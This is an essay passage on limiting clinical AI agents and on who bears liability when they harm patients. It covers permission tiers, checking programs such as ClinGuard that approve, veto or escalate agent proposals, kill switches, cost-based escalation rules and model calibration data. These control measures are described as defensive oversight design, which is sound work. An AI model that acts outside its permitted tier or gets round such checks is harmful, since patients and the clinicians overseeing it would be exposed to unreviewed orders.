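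The easiest way to limit an agent is to give it written instructions, but instructions alone aren't reliable. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, found that strict instructions reduced medical agents' needless access to patients' identities but didn't end it in three of five models. A check before each use of a tool nearly ended that access in the one model they tried it on.

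A hospital can use the agent's permissions in the record system to block tasks it isn't allowed to do. If an agent's account can't create medication orders, the agent can't place one, even if its instructions or a patient call for it. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, supports this approach. Its security rule is decades older than AI agents, but *Caging the Agents* (2026) argues that the rule's requirements for access controls and audit logs apply to these agents.

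Permissions for single tools can still combine badly. An agent that may read charts and may also message patients could send someone discharge instructions that no clinician has approved. Arora and colleagues would therefore forbid certain combinations of tools, and would require a check before any step that changes something. They sort the work of their hospital discharge agent into three tiers:

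| Tier | What the discharge agent does |
|---|---|
| Autonomous | Reads the chart, compares medication lists and looks up appointments |
| Advisory | Flags medication discrepancies and drafts discharge instructions for a clinician to approve |
| Prohibited | Signing discharge orders, sending instructions to the patient, or changing standing medication orders |

Even in the autonomous tier, the agent only reads and compares data, so a clinician still makes every decision about care. A hospital that wanted the agent to order potassium replacement on its own would have to move that one narrowly defined order into the autonomous tier, once the law allowed it.

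Under the policy, the agent also stops if a clinician overrides it or the system goes down. It logs every access to patient data and deletes the patient's details when the stay ends. After any model upgrade, the hospital repeats its tests of the tier boundaries, and clinicians sign off on the results.

Arora and colleagues also want developers to justify using an agent at all. In their example, the agent would have to cut discharge delays and medication errors by at least 20 percent over 90 patients. That might be enough patients to measure delays, but it is far too few to reveal rare medication errors. Two experienced practitioners, one from healthcare, helped shape the design, and nobody has yet tested it in a hospital.

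### Checking each action before it happens

Some designs add a separate program that checks each proposed action against the patient's current data. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) divides clinical work into "skills", such as estimating osteoporosis risk from a CT scan. Each skill must have a card that lists its intended patients, required data, exclusions, evidence and the human review it needs. The Clinical Harness blocks any skill without a card and any use outside the card's limits.

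The harness also fixes the order in which skills can run. A language model may propose the next step, but it can't create a new care pathway. In the osteoporosis example, one skill recommends treatment after checking allergies and kidney function, but it can't place an order or adjust a dose. The harness keeps a log that users can add to but not alter. If clinicians often override a skill or its performance falls, the hospital can restrict or suspend it.

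The Clinical Harness is only a proposal. Xu and colleagues wrote no code and collected no data for it. They recommend testing each skill separately, running the whole system silently alongside normal care, then studying it with clinicians in charge, and monitoring it after that. They accept that the harness can't make an unvalidated model safe. It could block a treatment that the card excludes, but it might allow a poor choice among the permitted treatments.

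*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a working prototype built at Duke University. The agent can't execute anything itself. It submits each proposal to a separate program, which applies fixed rules to approve it, return it for revision, veto it or escalate it. High-risk orders remain drafts until an authorized clinician signs them. Only low-risk administrative tasks may run without human approval, and the software withdraws that permission after near misses or if the checking program starts approving suspiciously many proposals. A kill switch can shut down a whole type of task.

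The researchers tested the checker by planting five kinds of fault in proposals, including made-up hospital policies and out-of-date patient data. It caught 91.1 percent of 1,000 faults in proposals about synthetic patients and 87.4 percent of 500 in proposals based on real hospital records. The checks and record-keeping took about a tenth of a second out of about 25 seconds for the whole process, so leaving them out would save little time.

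Wu and colleagues derived the faults from the checker's own rules, so the test shows that the rules work as written, but not that they cover the mistakes agents actually make. No proposal in the tests reached approval, partly because the patient records lacked required forms. To judge whether the checker is useful, hospitals still need to know how often it would approve sound proposals. Duke plans a trial in which hospital units switch from usual care to ClinGuard at randomly chosen times. Hospitals elsewhere may struggle to install such a system, because record-system vendors commonly let outside software read data but tightly restrict its ability to write orders.

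### When review is worth its cost

Fixed rules can't settle every case. An agent may have permission to order potassium and still be unsure about a particular patient. Whether it should act or escalate depends on four quantities:

- *q* is the chance that the agent's decision is wrong.
- *H* is the cost of the harm if a wrong decision takes effect.
- *R* is the cost of having a clinician review the decision.
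- *c* is the share of errors that review catches.

If the agent acts alone, the expected cost is *qH*. If a clinician reviews the decision, the hospital pays *R*, and the errors that the clinician misses still cost *q*(1 − *c*)*H* on average. Review is the cheaper option when

*R* + *q*(1 − *c*)*H* < *qH*.

Subtracting *q*(1 − *c*)*H* from both sides leaves

*qHc* > *R*, or equivalently *q* > *R* ÷ (*Hc*).

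Suppose an error costs $5,000 and a review costs $10 (four minutes of a doctor's time at $150 an hour). If review catches every error, the agent should escalate whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 0.2 percent. If review catches only half, the cutoff rises to 0.4 percent.

This kind of rule is much older than AI agents. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) credits Chow with establishing the "reject option", in which software declines to decide uncertain cases. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same cutoff for language models, assuming the human reviewer is always right.

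The formula has the odd consequence that the agent should act alone more often when reviewers are worse, because poor reviews prevent less harm for their cost. But the formula compares only letting the agent act alone with reviewing its work. If the agent is wrong 5 percent of the time and review catches half of its errors, each reviewed case still carries an expected $125 of harm. A hospital in that position should improve the review or take the task away from the agent.

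If reviewers also turn a fraction *h* of the agent's correct decisions into errors, and those errors are just as harmful, the cutoff becomes (*R*/*H* + *h*) ÷ (*c* + *h*). With *c* at 0.5, an *h* of 0.1 percent raises the cutoff from 0.4 to about 0.6 percent.

Yu and colleagues show that when clinicians don't have time to review every case above the cutoff, they should take the cases where review is expected to save the most. For example, a case with a 0.1 percent chance of a $50,000 injury (an expected cost of $50) should come before a case with a 2 percent chance of a $500 injury (an expected cost of $10).

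Different errors also need different cutoffs for review. Yu and colleagues give the example of software that predicts when a river will be too warm for salmon. They treat a missed warning as being as bad as 100 reviews, and a false alarm as bad as 3. If review catches every error, a prediction that the river is safe needs checking when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1 percent, while a warning needs checking only above 33 percent. A potassium agent also needs different cutoffs, because giving a full dose to a patient with failing kidneys is much more dangerous than briefly delaying treatment of a slightly low result.

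Somebody also has to choose *H*, because the formula doesn't determine how much an injury to a patient should count. If a hospital valued the harm at $500 instead of $5,000, the cutoff with perfect review would rise from 0.2 to 2 percent, and the agent would act alone on much riskier cases.

### When stated confidence is wrong

The rule also needs *q* to be well calibrated. Suppose an agent reports a 0.1 percent chance of error but is actually wrong 1 percent of the time. The reported figure is below the cutoff whether review catches all errors or half of them, so the agent acts alone. Over 10,000 orders, it makes about 100 errors instead of 10. Those errors cost $500,000, or $50 per order. Perfect review would have prevented them for $10 per order, or $100,000 in total.

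An agent can also be too cautious and send clinicians cases it could have handled. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that consistent overconfidence and consistent underconfidence both raise the expected cost.

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' confidence with their accuracy on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. It then replaced the right answer to each question with the option "insufficient information" and counted how often the models chose it.

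| Model | Average stated confidence | Correct answers | Chose "insufficient information" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 82.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 78.4% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 70.6% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 90.8% | 75.0% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.7% | 49.8% | 23.8% |

GPT-5 was fairly well calibrated on the ordinary questions, but it usually picked a wrong answer when the correct one was removed from the options. That second test is somewhat unfair, since a question can contain plenty of information even if the correct answer isn't listed. All five models are also well behind today's best. Still, the results show that good calibration on familiar questions doesn't guarantee that a model will stop when it should.

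A test of this size also can't measure the small risks that matter here. A potassium agent has to distinguish a 0.1 percent chance of error from a 1 percent chance. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, a hospital would need about 1,500 cases without an error to show that the true rate was below the 0.2 percent cutoff, and it would need that many for each kind of patient.

Models also vary in how readily they escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on nonmedical decisions, such as predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel. GPT-5-mini escalated half of its cases when its chance of being right was about 53 percent, while the smaller GPT-5-nano escalated half when its chance was about 91 percent. Most models were overconfident, and overconfidence appeared in 66 percent of the comparisons. A vendor that swaps models could therefore change how much an agent does on its own, even if nobody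 edits its permissions.

The arithmetic is easy to automate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a small model to apply the cost rule, and it made almost no mistakes when given the accuracy of its predictions. Without that figure, it made up its own and chose correctly only about 84 percent of the time. A hospital would do better to put the cutoff in ordinary code and estimate *q* from the agent's record on similar patients. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) offers some support for this, finding that choosing cases for clinician review by calibrated evidence reduced errors in cancer patients' treatment histories faster than relying on the model's stated confidence.

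A hospital has no such record when it first deploys an agent. Yu and colleagues' software sends unfamiliar data to a human, and when they tried it at ten other river stations, it sent every case to a human. An agent new to a hospital might reasonably start by doing the same, though this would save no reviewing time at first.

### What prescribers want the software to do

LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 American prescribers about many of these features. Three quarters were physicians, most of the rest were nurse practitioners, and 86 percent used AI at work. Support for low-risk renewals without sign-off was 23.5 percent, but fell to 14 percent for medically complex patients. Opposition to high-risk renewals and to new prescriptions was similar, at more than 83 percent for each.

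About two thirds of the prescribers (67.4 percent) said they would not permit AI to prescribe without a calibrated system for escalating uncertain cases. This group may include people who oppose all AI prescribing, so the figure doesn't show how many would permit it with such a system. The prescribers also rated two agents for safety on a five-point scale, where 3 meant no safer than an agent that never escalates. The calibrated agent averaged 3.71 and the uncalibrated one 2.06. The uncalibrated agent may have scored below 3 because prescribers worried that clinicians would assume any case it didn't escalate was safe.

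The prescribers disagreed about who should set the cutoff. No single option won a majority, but 59.5 percent in total chose a regulator, an independent clinical board or a body that includes several interest groups. Only 5.3 percent chose the AI company.

What they wanted to see after an escalation depended on why the agent was unsure:

| Reason for the uncertainty | Show competing options with confidence levels | Show only the patient's data |
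|---|---|---|
| Several drugs are reasonable and the evidence doesn't favor one | 71.0% | 15.3% |
| The agent's training data included few similar patients | 36.9% | 46.9% |

Researchers distinguish between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. LaRocco and colleagues recommend hiding the agent's suggestion when the uncertainty is epistemic, because the suggestion then has little basis and automation bias could lead a clinician to accept it.

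However, hiding an AI's suggestion can also cause errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for written cases of acute respiratory failure. On decisions where the AI tended to be wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62 percent of the time without AI and 50 percent when they saw its predictions. Replacing those predictions with a message that the model "defers to you" restored some of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then withheld needed treatment more often than they had without AI. Some may have taken the message as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, so a hospital should test the wording before relying on it.

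LaRocco and colleagues also described four cases in which an AI prescription seriously harmed a patient and asked the prescribers to rate each party's responsibility from 0 to 5. On average, the prescribers held organizations (the AI company, the regulator and the health system) more responsible than individuals in all four cases. The gap was smallest when the agent had reported low confidence and the clinician had reviewed and agreed with its choice. Patients received the lowest ratings, even though they had consented to the use of AI. The average for individuals includes these patients, so it understates the responsibility the prescribers assigned to the clinician.

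Most of the prescribers came from one university hospital system, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. The survey also had no question about whether prescribers would accept responsibility for a case they had too little time to review.

LaRocco and colleagues conclude that safe prescribing software would look more like a closely supervised assistant than an autonomous agent. They are probably right about broad prescribing, but for a narrow task, fixed exclusions can provide much of the necessary control. For example, a rule can stop the agent when a patient's creatinine is too high, regardless of the model's confidence score.

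### What developers have built so far

Many tools for healthcare agents lack even a written limit. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 557 healthcare skills on ClawHub, a public site where developers share instructions and scripts for AI agents. Only 163 (29 percent) had a disclaimer or a statement of scope. The researchers classified 307 of the 557 as able to influence or drive a clinical decision. Thirteen of the most consequential skills also gave the agent high autonomy, including one that could call emergency services for a user who didn't respond.

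The study also found that technical permissions are a poor guide to clinical risk. A skill that can only produce text may seem harmless to a security reviewer, but a patient could stop taking a drug because of that text. A hospital that sorts tasks into tiers therefore has to consider how people will use the output, as well as which tools the agent can access.

A language model labeled the skills from their written instructions, and the researchers didn't observe anyone using the skills. The most popular healthcare skill had only 230 installations. The findings describe what developers share on one website and are weak evidence of what hospitals use.

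Healthcare organizations seem to have been much more cautious. Between August and December 2025, Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States who develop, deploy or use healthcare AI. Nearly all said current systems need constant human oversight, and one researcher called them "0% autonomous". Another participant described software that cut the time to program a brain stimulator from fifteen minutes to five, but a clinician still checked the settings before they took effect. Participants attributed the caution to legal liability and unreliable answers. They couldn't agree on what "agentic" meant.

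IDx-DR has screened for eye disease without a clinician since 2018, so Aránguiz Dias and colleagues go too far when they conclude that fully autonomous AI doesn't exist in clinical care. Their interviews also ended just before Utah's first prescribing pilot began, and only one participant was a nurse. But the study is reasonable evidence that, at the end of 2025, most so-called agents in American healthcare could only advise.

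### Where a rule still needs judgment

Software can enforce a list of permitted tasks, but people have to write it. A programmer can't translate the ban on delegating nursing judgment into software permissions until someone decides which tasks require judgment. Clinicians disagree about this even for tasks as ordinary as renewing a prescription.

ClinGuard replaces vague clinical terms with measurements. For example, it can treat a patient's circulation as unstable when the average arterial pressure stays below 65 millimeters of mercury for more than 15 minutes. A patient whose pressure has just fallen from 90 to 66 would not count as unstable under that rule, though a nurse might be alarmed. A hospital can choose a different number, but whoever chooses it is making the judgment in advance, much as they do when they approve a standing order. This works when they can foresee what will matter.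 Software can also record that a doctor signed an order, but not whether the doctor thought about the patient first.

Suppose a potassium protocol excludes patients with a creatinine above 1.5 milligrams per deciliter. A small, elderly patient's creatinine doubles overnight from 0.6 to 1.2, which suggests that the kidneys are failing. Because 1.2 is still below the cutoff, the software would follow its rule correctly and order the full 40 milliequivalents of potassium. The hospital could add a rule about sudden rises, but only if someone thought of it.

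## Who is responsible when an AI agent harms a patient?

If that potassium order injured the patient, a court would have to decide who should pay, even though the software had followed its rule correctly. American judges developed the law on medical injuries for human clinicians and ordinary products. Few have applied it to AI, and no reported decision appears to involve an agent that treated a patient without a clinician's review.

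### Claims against clinicians and hospitals

In a malpractice claim, the patient must prove that a clinician owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. Jurors usually hear each side's experts describe what a reasonably careful clinician would have done. Nobody can sue software, so the patient must identify a clinician who made the decision or should have made it. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that the standard of care may come to include AI, in which case a doctor could be at fault for not using it.

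A doctor can also be liable for supervising someone badly. Courts have a fairly clear idea of how an attending should supervise a resident, because attendings have done it for generations. No such custom exists for supervising an agent that completes hundreds of tasks a day.

Under vicarious liability, employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work even if the employer did nothing wrong, which is why hospitals pay for nurses' mistakes. A hospital could argue that this rule doesn't apply to an AI agent, because an agent isn't an employee and can't be negligent. In a small Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline similarly suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own wrong advice about fares. The tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed,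 modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Hospitals can also be liable for their own negligence. Since *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*, a 1965 Illinois case, courts in many states have held them responsible for failures such as poor oversight of staff. This kind of liability suits AI agents better than most other kinds, because a hospital chooses the agent, connects it to patient records and decides who monitors it. But jurors may compare the hospital with others, and most hospitals lack the means to oversee AI properly, so a badly run program might look normal.

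Discipline by a licensing board gives the patient no money, even when there is a license holder to punish.

### Claims against the company

A patient who sues the maker of a product must usually show a defect in its design, manufacture or warnings. Courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, and a language model that is wrong once in a thousand cases has no obvious broken part to show a jury. *Explainability matters* (2025) warns that patients may sue the doctor or hospital even when the manufacturer is at fault, because it is hard to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the injury. New European Union rules, which apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, count software as a product. They also let courts presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it too hard to prove.

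American device makers have two further defenses. Federal law blocks many claims over the highest-risk devices, and makers can often meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor, whom courts call a "learned intermediary". The second defense makes little sense for an agent that treats patients with no doctor in between.

Mello and Guha (2024) found only 51 American court decisions about patients physically injured in connection with software. One was *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023), an Alabama wrongful-death case about a screening tool for heart abnormalities. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the developer escaped liability because its license agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A developer could hardly rely on such a clause if it sold an agent to make those decisions.

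Some courts have been less favorable to developers. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide. The parties later agreed to settle, so there was no verdict. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for the AI they design, train and deploy.

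### A renewal that should have stopped

Suppose a 70-year-old woman is treated for heart failure with spironolactone, which raises potassium. A test twelve days ago showed that her creatinine had risen from 1.0 to 2.6 milligrams per deciliter. The agent has access to the result but renews the drug for 90 days. Two weeks later her potassium is so high that her heart stops, and she survives with brain damage.

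The patient may also have a claim against the clinician who ordered the blood test and didn't act on it, regardless of who reviewed the renewal. She would have to prove that a proper review would have prevented the injury. This is fairly easy here, since a careful doctor would have stopped the drug or at least checked her potassium.

If a physician had approved the renewal, this would be an ordinary malpractice case. Experts would testify that a careful doctor checks kidney function before renewing spironolactone, and relying on the agent's draft would not excuse the mistake. The physician's employer would normally be liable as well. If the approval screen had hidden the new result or shown an old one, the physician could try to shift some of the blame to the hospital or the developer.

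If the physician had signed 500 renewals in an eight-hour shift that day, the average time available for each would have been about 58 seconds. Being busy isn't normally a defense to an injured patient's claim, and her lawyer could argue that the physician must have known the reviews were inadequate. The same number would be strong evidence against the hospital if the hospital had set the workload.

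If the physician had instead supervised the 500 by checking a 5 percent sample, there would be a 95 percent chance that nobody looked at her renewal. In that case, the physician made no decision about her and may not have owed her an individual duty of care. She would have to claim negligent supervision, for instance by showing that earlier samples had revealed missed kidney results and the physician had let the agent continue.

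If no clinician was involved in the renewal, the patient would sue the organization that ran the agent and probably the developer. Her case would be strong because a fixed rule that checks creatinine is an obvious and inexpensive safeguard. Careless design would be much harder to prove if the agent had misjudged something subtler, such as whether her tiredness was a side effect. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a review of medical agents, describes liability as unresolved when no human is in the loop.

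### Three ways to divide responsibility

On October 29, 2026, the AMA published a brief on liability for clinical AI. Its test assigns responsibility by "each party's authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm", as quoted by Nonalgorithmic. Developers would be responsible for what they build, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the clinical judgment they can meaningfully exercise. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA also objects to vendors' indemnification clauses, which determine who covers whose losses after a claim.

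The best argument for this approach is that it makes whoever could have prevented the injury pay for it. Only the developer or the hospital can add a kidney rule to the agent, and only the hospital can reduce a quota of 500 renewals. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the AMA's argument that physicians shouldn't have to protect patients from harm by AI when so much about the technology is outside their control.

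But an injured patient doesn't know who had which information, and each defendant can blame the other two. The AMA's test would work better if the patient could collect full damages from the organization that ran the agent. That organization could then use the test to recover the other defendants' shares.

In November the AMA went further, calling for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI injures a patient despite being used as intended. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations. Read broadly, the protection could cover a physician who approved the spironolactone without opening the laboratory results, if approving drafts was the intended use. Under the October test, that physician would still be responsible, because they could have seen the creatinine.

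ALEC's draft model act for licensing AI companies places responsibility first on the company. A licensed service owes a professional duty to a patient it treats who reasonably relies on it, and it can face a civil claim. The act holds the service to a human standard of care, which would help the woman in the example a good deal because she could argue that no careful doctor would have renewed the drug, without having to find a defect in the code. The company would also need "tail" insurance, which pays claims that arrive after it has closed. That coverage would have to last for the state's malpractice time limit plus one year.

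The draft's suggested insurance limits suit one doctor better than an agent with thousands of patients. If the missing kidney rule injured 20 people and each had losses of $500,000, the claims would total $10 million, over three times the suggested limit of $3 million. But the draft requires coverage to reflect the number of patient encounters, so a state could demand more.

The act would also cap non-economic damages, such as compensation for pain, against companies in the sandbox that substantially comply with it. Each state would set the amount, and the cap wouldn't apply to gross negligence, reckless disregard or willful misconduct. Many states already cap these damages for malpractice by human clinicians, but a cap hurts retired patients most because they have little lost income to claim instead. Companies with a provisional license for fully autonomous care would have to warn patients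 about the cap. The cap also covers companies whose AI works under supervision, but the draft doesn't require them to give this warning.

Bihorac objects in Nonalgorithmic that the act shields the company's medical director, the only physician in the structure. The act protects the director only from automatic liability for the AI's output, so a director who carelessly approved an escalation policy with no kidney check could still face a claim for that decision. Without some protection, few physicians would accept responsibility for thousands of patients they never see.

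The oldest of the three rules, which is roughly the FSMB's position, makes the clinician who signs responsible. It gives the patient a named person to sue and fits the malpractice insurance that clinicians already carry. The rule is hard to improve on when a doctor reviews 20 renewals with the full record open. It works badly at 500 renewals, because the threat of a lawsuit doesn't give the doctor more time to review them.

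Applied to the spironolactone renewal, the rules would probably give these results:

| Rule | Physician approved it with time to review | Physician signed 500 that day | No clinician reviewed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMA's October test | The physician, if the kidney result was visible | Mainly the health system, if it set the workload | The health system and the developer |
| Model act | The licensed company, and the physician for their own negligence | The same | The licensed company |
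| Whoever signs | The physician | The physician | Nobody |

### Blame for what clinicians can't control

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the technology. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Some doctors expect to be blamed in this way. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* thought the fault would ultimately be the doctor's, because the doctor is "supposed to be overseeing it".

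Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe a "double bind" in American malpractice law, in which doctors are responsible both for following harmful AI advice and for ignoring helpful advice. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that the two risks aren't equal.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes an experiment in which American adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy (900 milligrams) or a nonstandard one (4,500 milligrams). The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. The researchers analyzed 1,356 responses after excluding some participants, mainly those who failed comprehension checks.

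Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints. Higher ratings mean less blame:

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
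|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

A doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose gave the same 4,500 milligrams as one who accepted its advice to give the nonstandard dose, so comparing the two shows how much the AI's agreement protected the doctor. In 2020 the difference was 1.22 points among Americans, and in 2023 it was only 0.42. The protection seems real but may be shrinking, although differences between the samples could explain some of the change.

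A radiologist who misses something that AI correctly flagged seems more likely to be held liable than one who used no AI. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73 percent sided with the patient when AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 56 percent when the radiologist had used no AI.

These studies are good evidence that following AI is not legally dangerous in itself. They are much weaker evidence about blame for things doctors can't control, because the doctor in each story was free to decide and did not have to work with only 58 seconds per case or without a test result that had been hidden. Participants also read a short story alone, without the opposing experts and group deliberation of a real trial. The prescribers LaRocco and colleagues surveyed held organizations more responsible than individuals,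 but prescribers aren't neutral on that question.

A more useful experiment would tell mock jurors about the spironolactone case, varying whether the physician had 20 or 500 renewals that day and whether the screen showed the creatinine. Jurors would then divide the damages among the physician, the hospital and the developer. If the physician's share barely fell with 500 renewals and the creatinine hidden, the crumple zone would be a real danger. For now, people fear it mostly because it is much easier to prove a case against a doctor than against a software company.

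### How liability sets an agent's scope

Hospitals and insurers can restrict an agent long before any court rules on it. *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of slides from the nurses' insurance provider NSO, suggests judging a tool by how likely it is to err, whether anyone could catch the error, how much harm it could do, and how easily a patient could win compensation. Errors are easier to catch when an agent's potassium orders pass through a nurse than when an agent renews prescriptions for people at home.

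The slides advise buyers to negotiate for help with monitoring, adequate insurance for the developer, a promise to cover the buyer's losses, and an exemption from the vendor's disclaimers. Small practices may have little power to get these terms. An opinion article on KevinMD (2026) criticizes vendors whose terms put all the risk from a model's mistakes on the clinician's license. It argues that a general disclaimer was acceptable for scheduling software but isn't for software that writes a suicide risk assessment.

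Insurers may end up with more influence than regulators over which drugs are permitted. If an injury claim cost $400,000 on average and one renewal in 100,000 led to a claim, claims alone would use up Doctronic's $4 fee. At one in 10,000, they would cost $40 per renewal. A company might therefore be able to insure renewals of allergy pills but not of blood thinners, even if its license allowed both.

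Insurers also have little data to set prices, and one fault can produce many claims at once. Doctronic announced in January 2026 that it had obtained malpractice insurance for its AI, so coverage is possible at least for a small pilot. Other insurers have been more wary, and Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI the same month. The exclusions apply to general business liability, not malpractice, but a hospital or AI company would still need to check for gaps between its policies.

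A hospital's lawyers may also insist on a clinician's signature, even if the clinician's review catches few errors, because the hospital could then point to a licensed person's judgment. The agent's scope would formally be narrow, but the review would take under a minute.

Such an arrangement needs clinicians who are willing to sign. One prescriber in the survey by LaRocco and colleagues would never want to use AI if clinicians had any responsibility for its prescriptions, and another thought clinicians who take on liability should be paid for it. In a document on the White House's AI action plan, the AMA said liability is a top concern that makes physicians hesitate to adopt AI. A hospital that wanted doctors to supervise its renewal agent would probably have to pay for their time, limit the number of renewals per shift, and promise in writing to cover claims over errors they could not realistically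 have caught.
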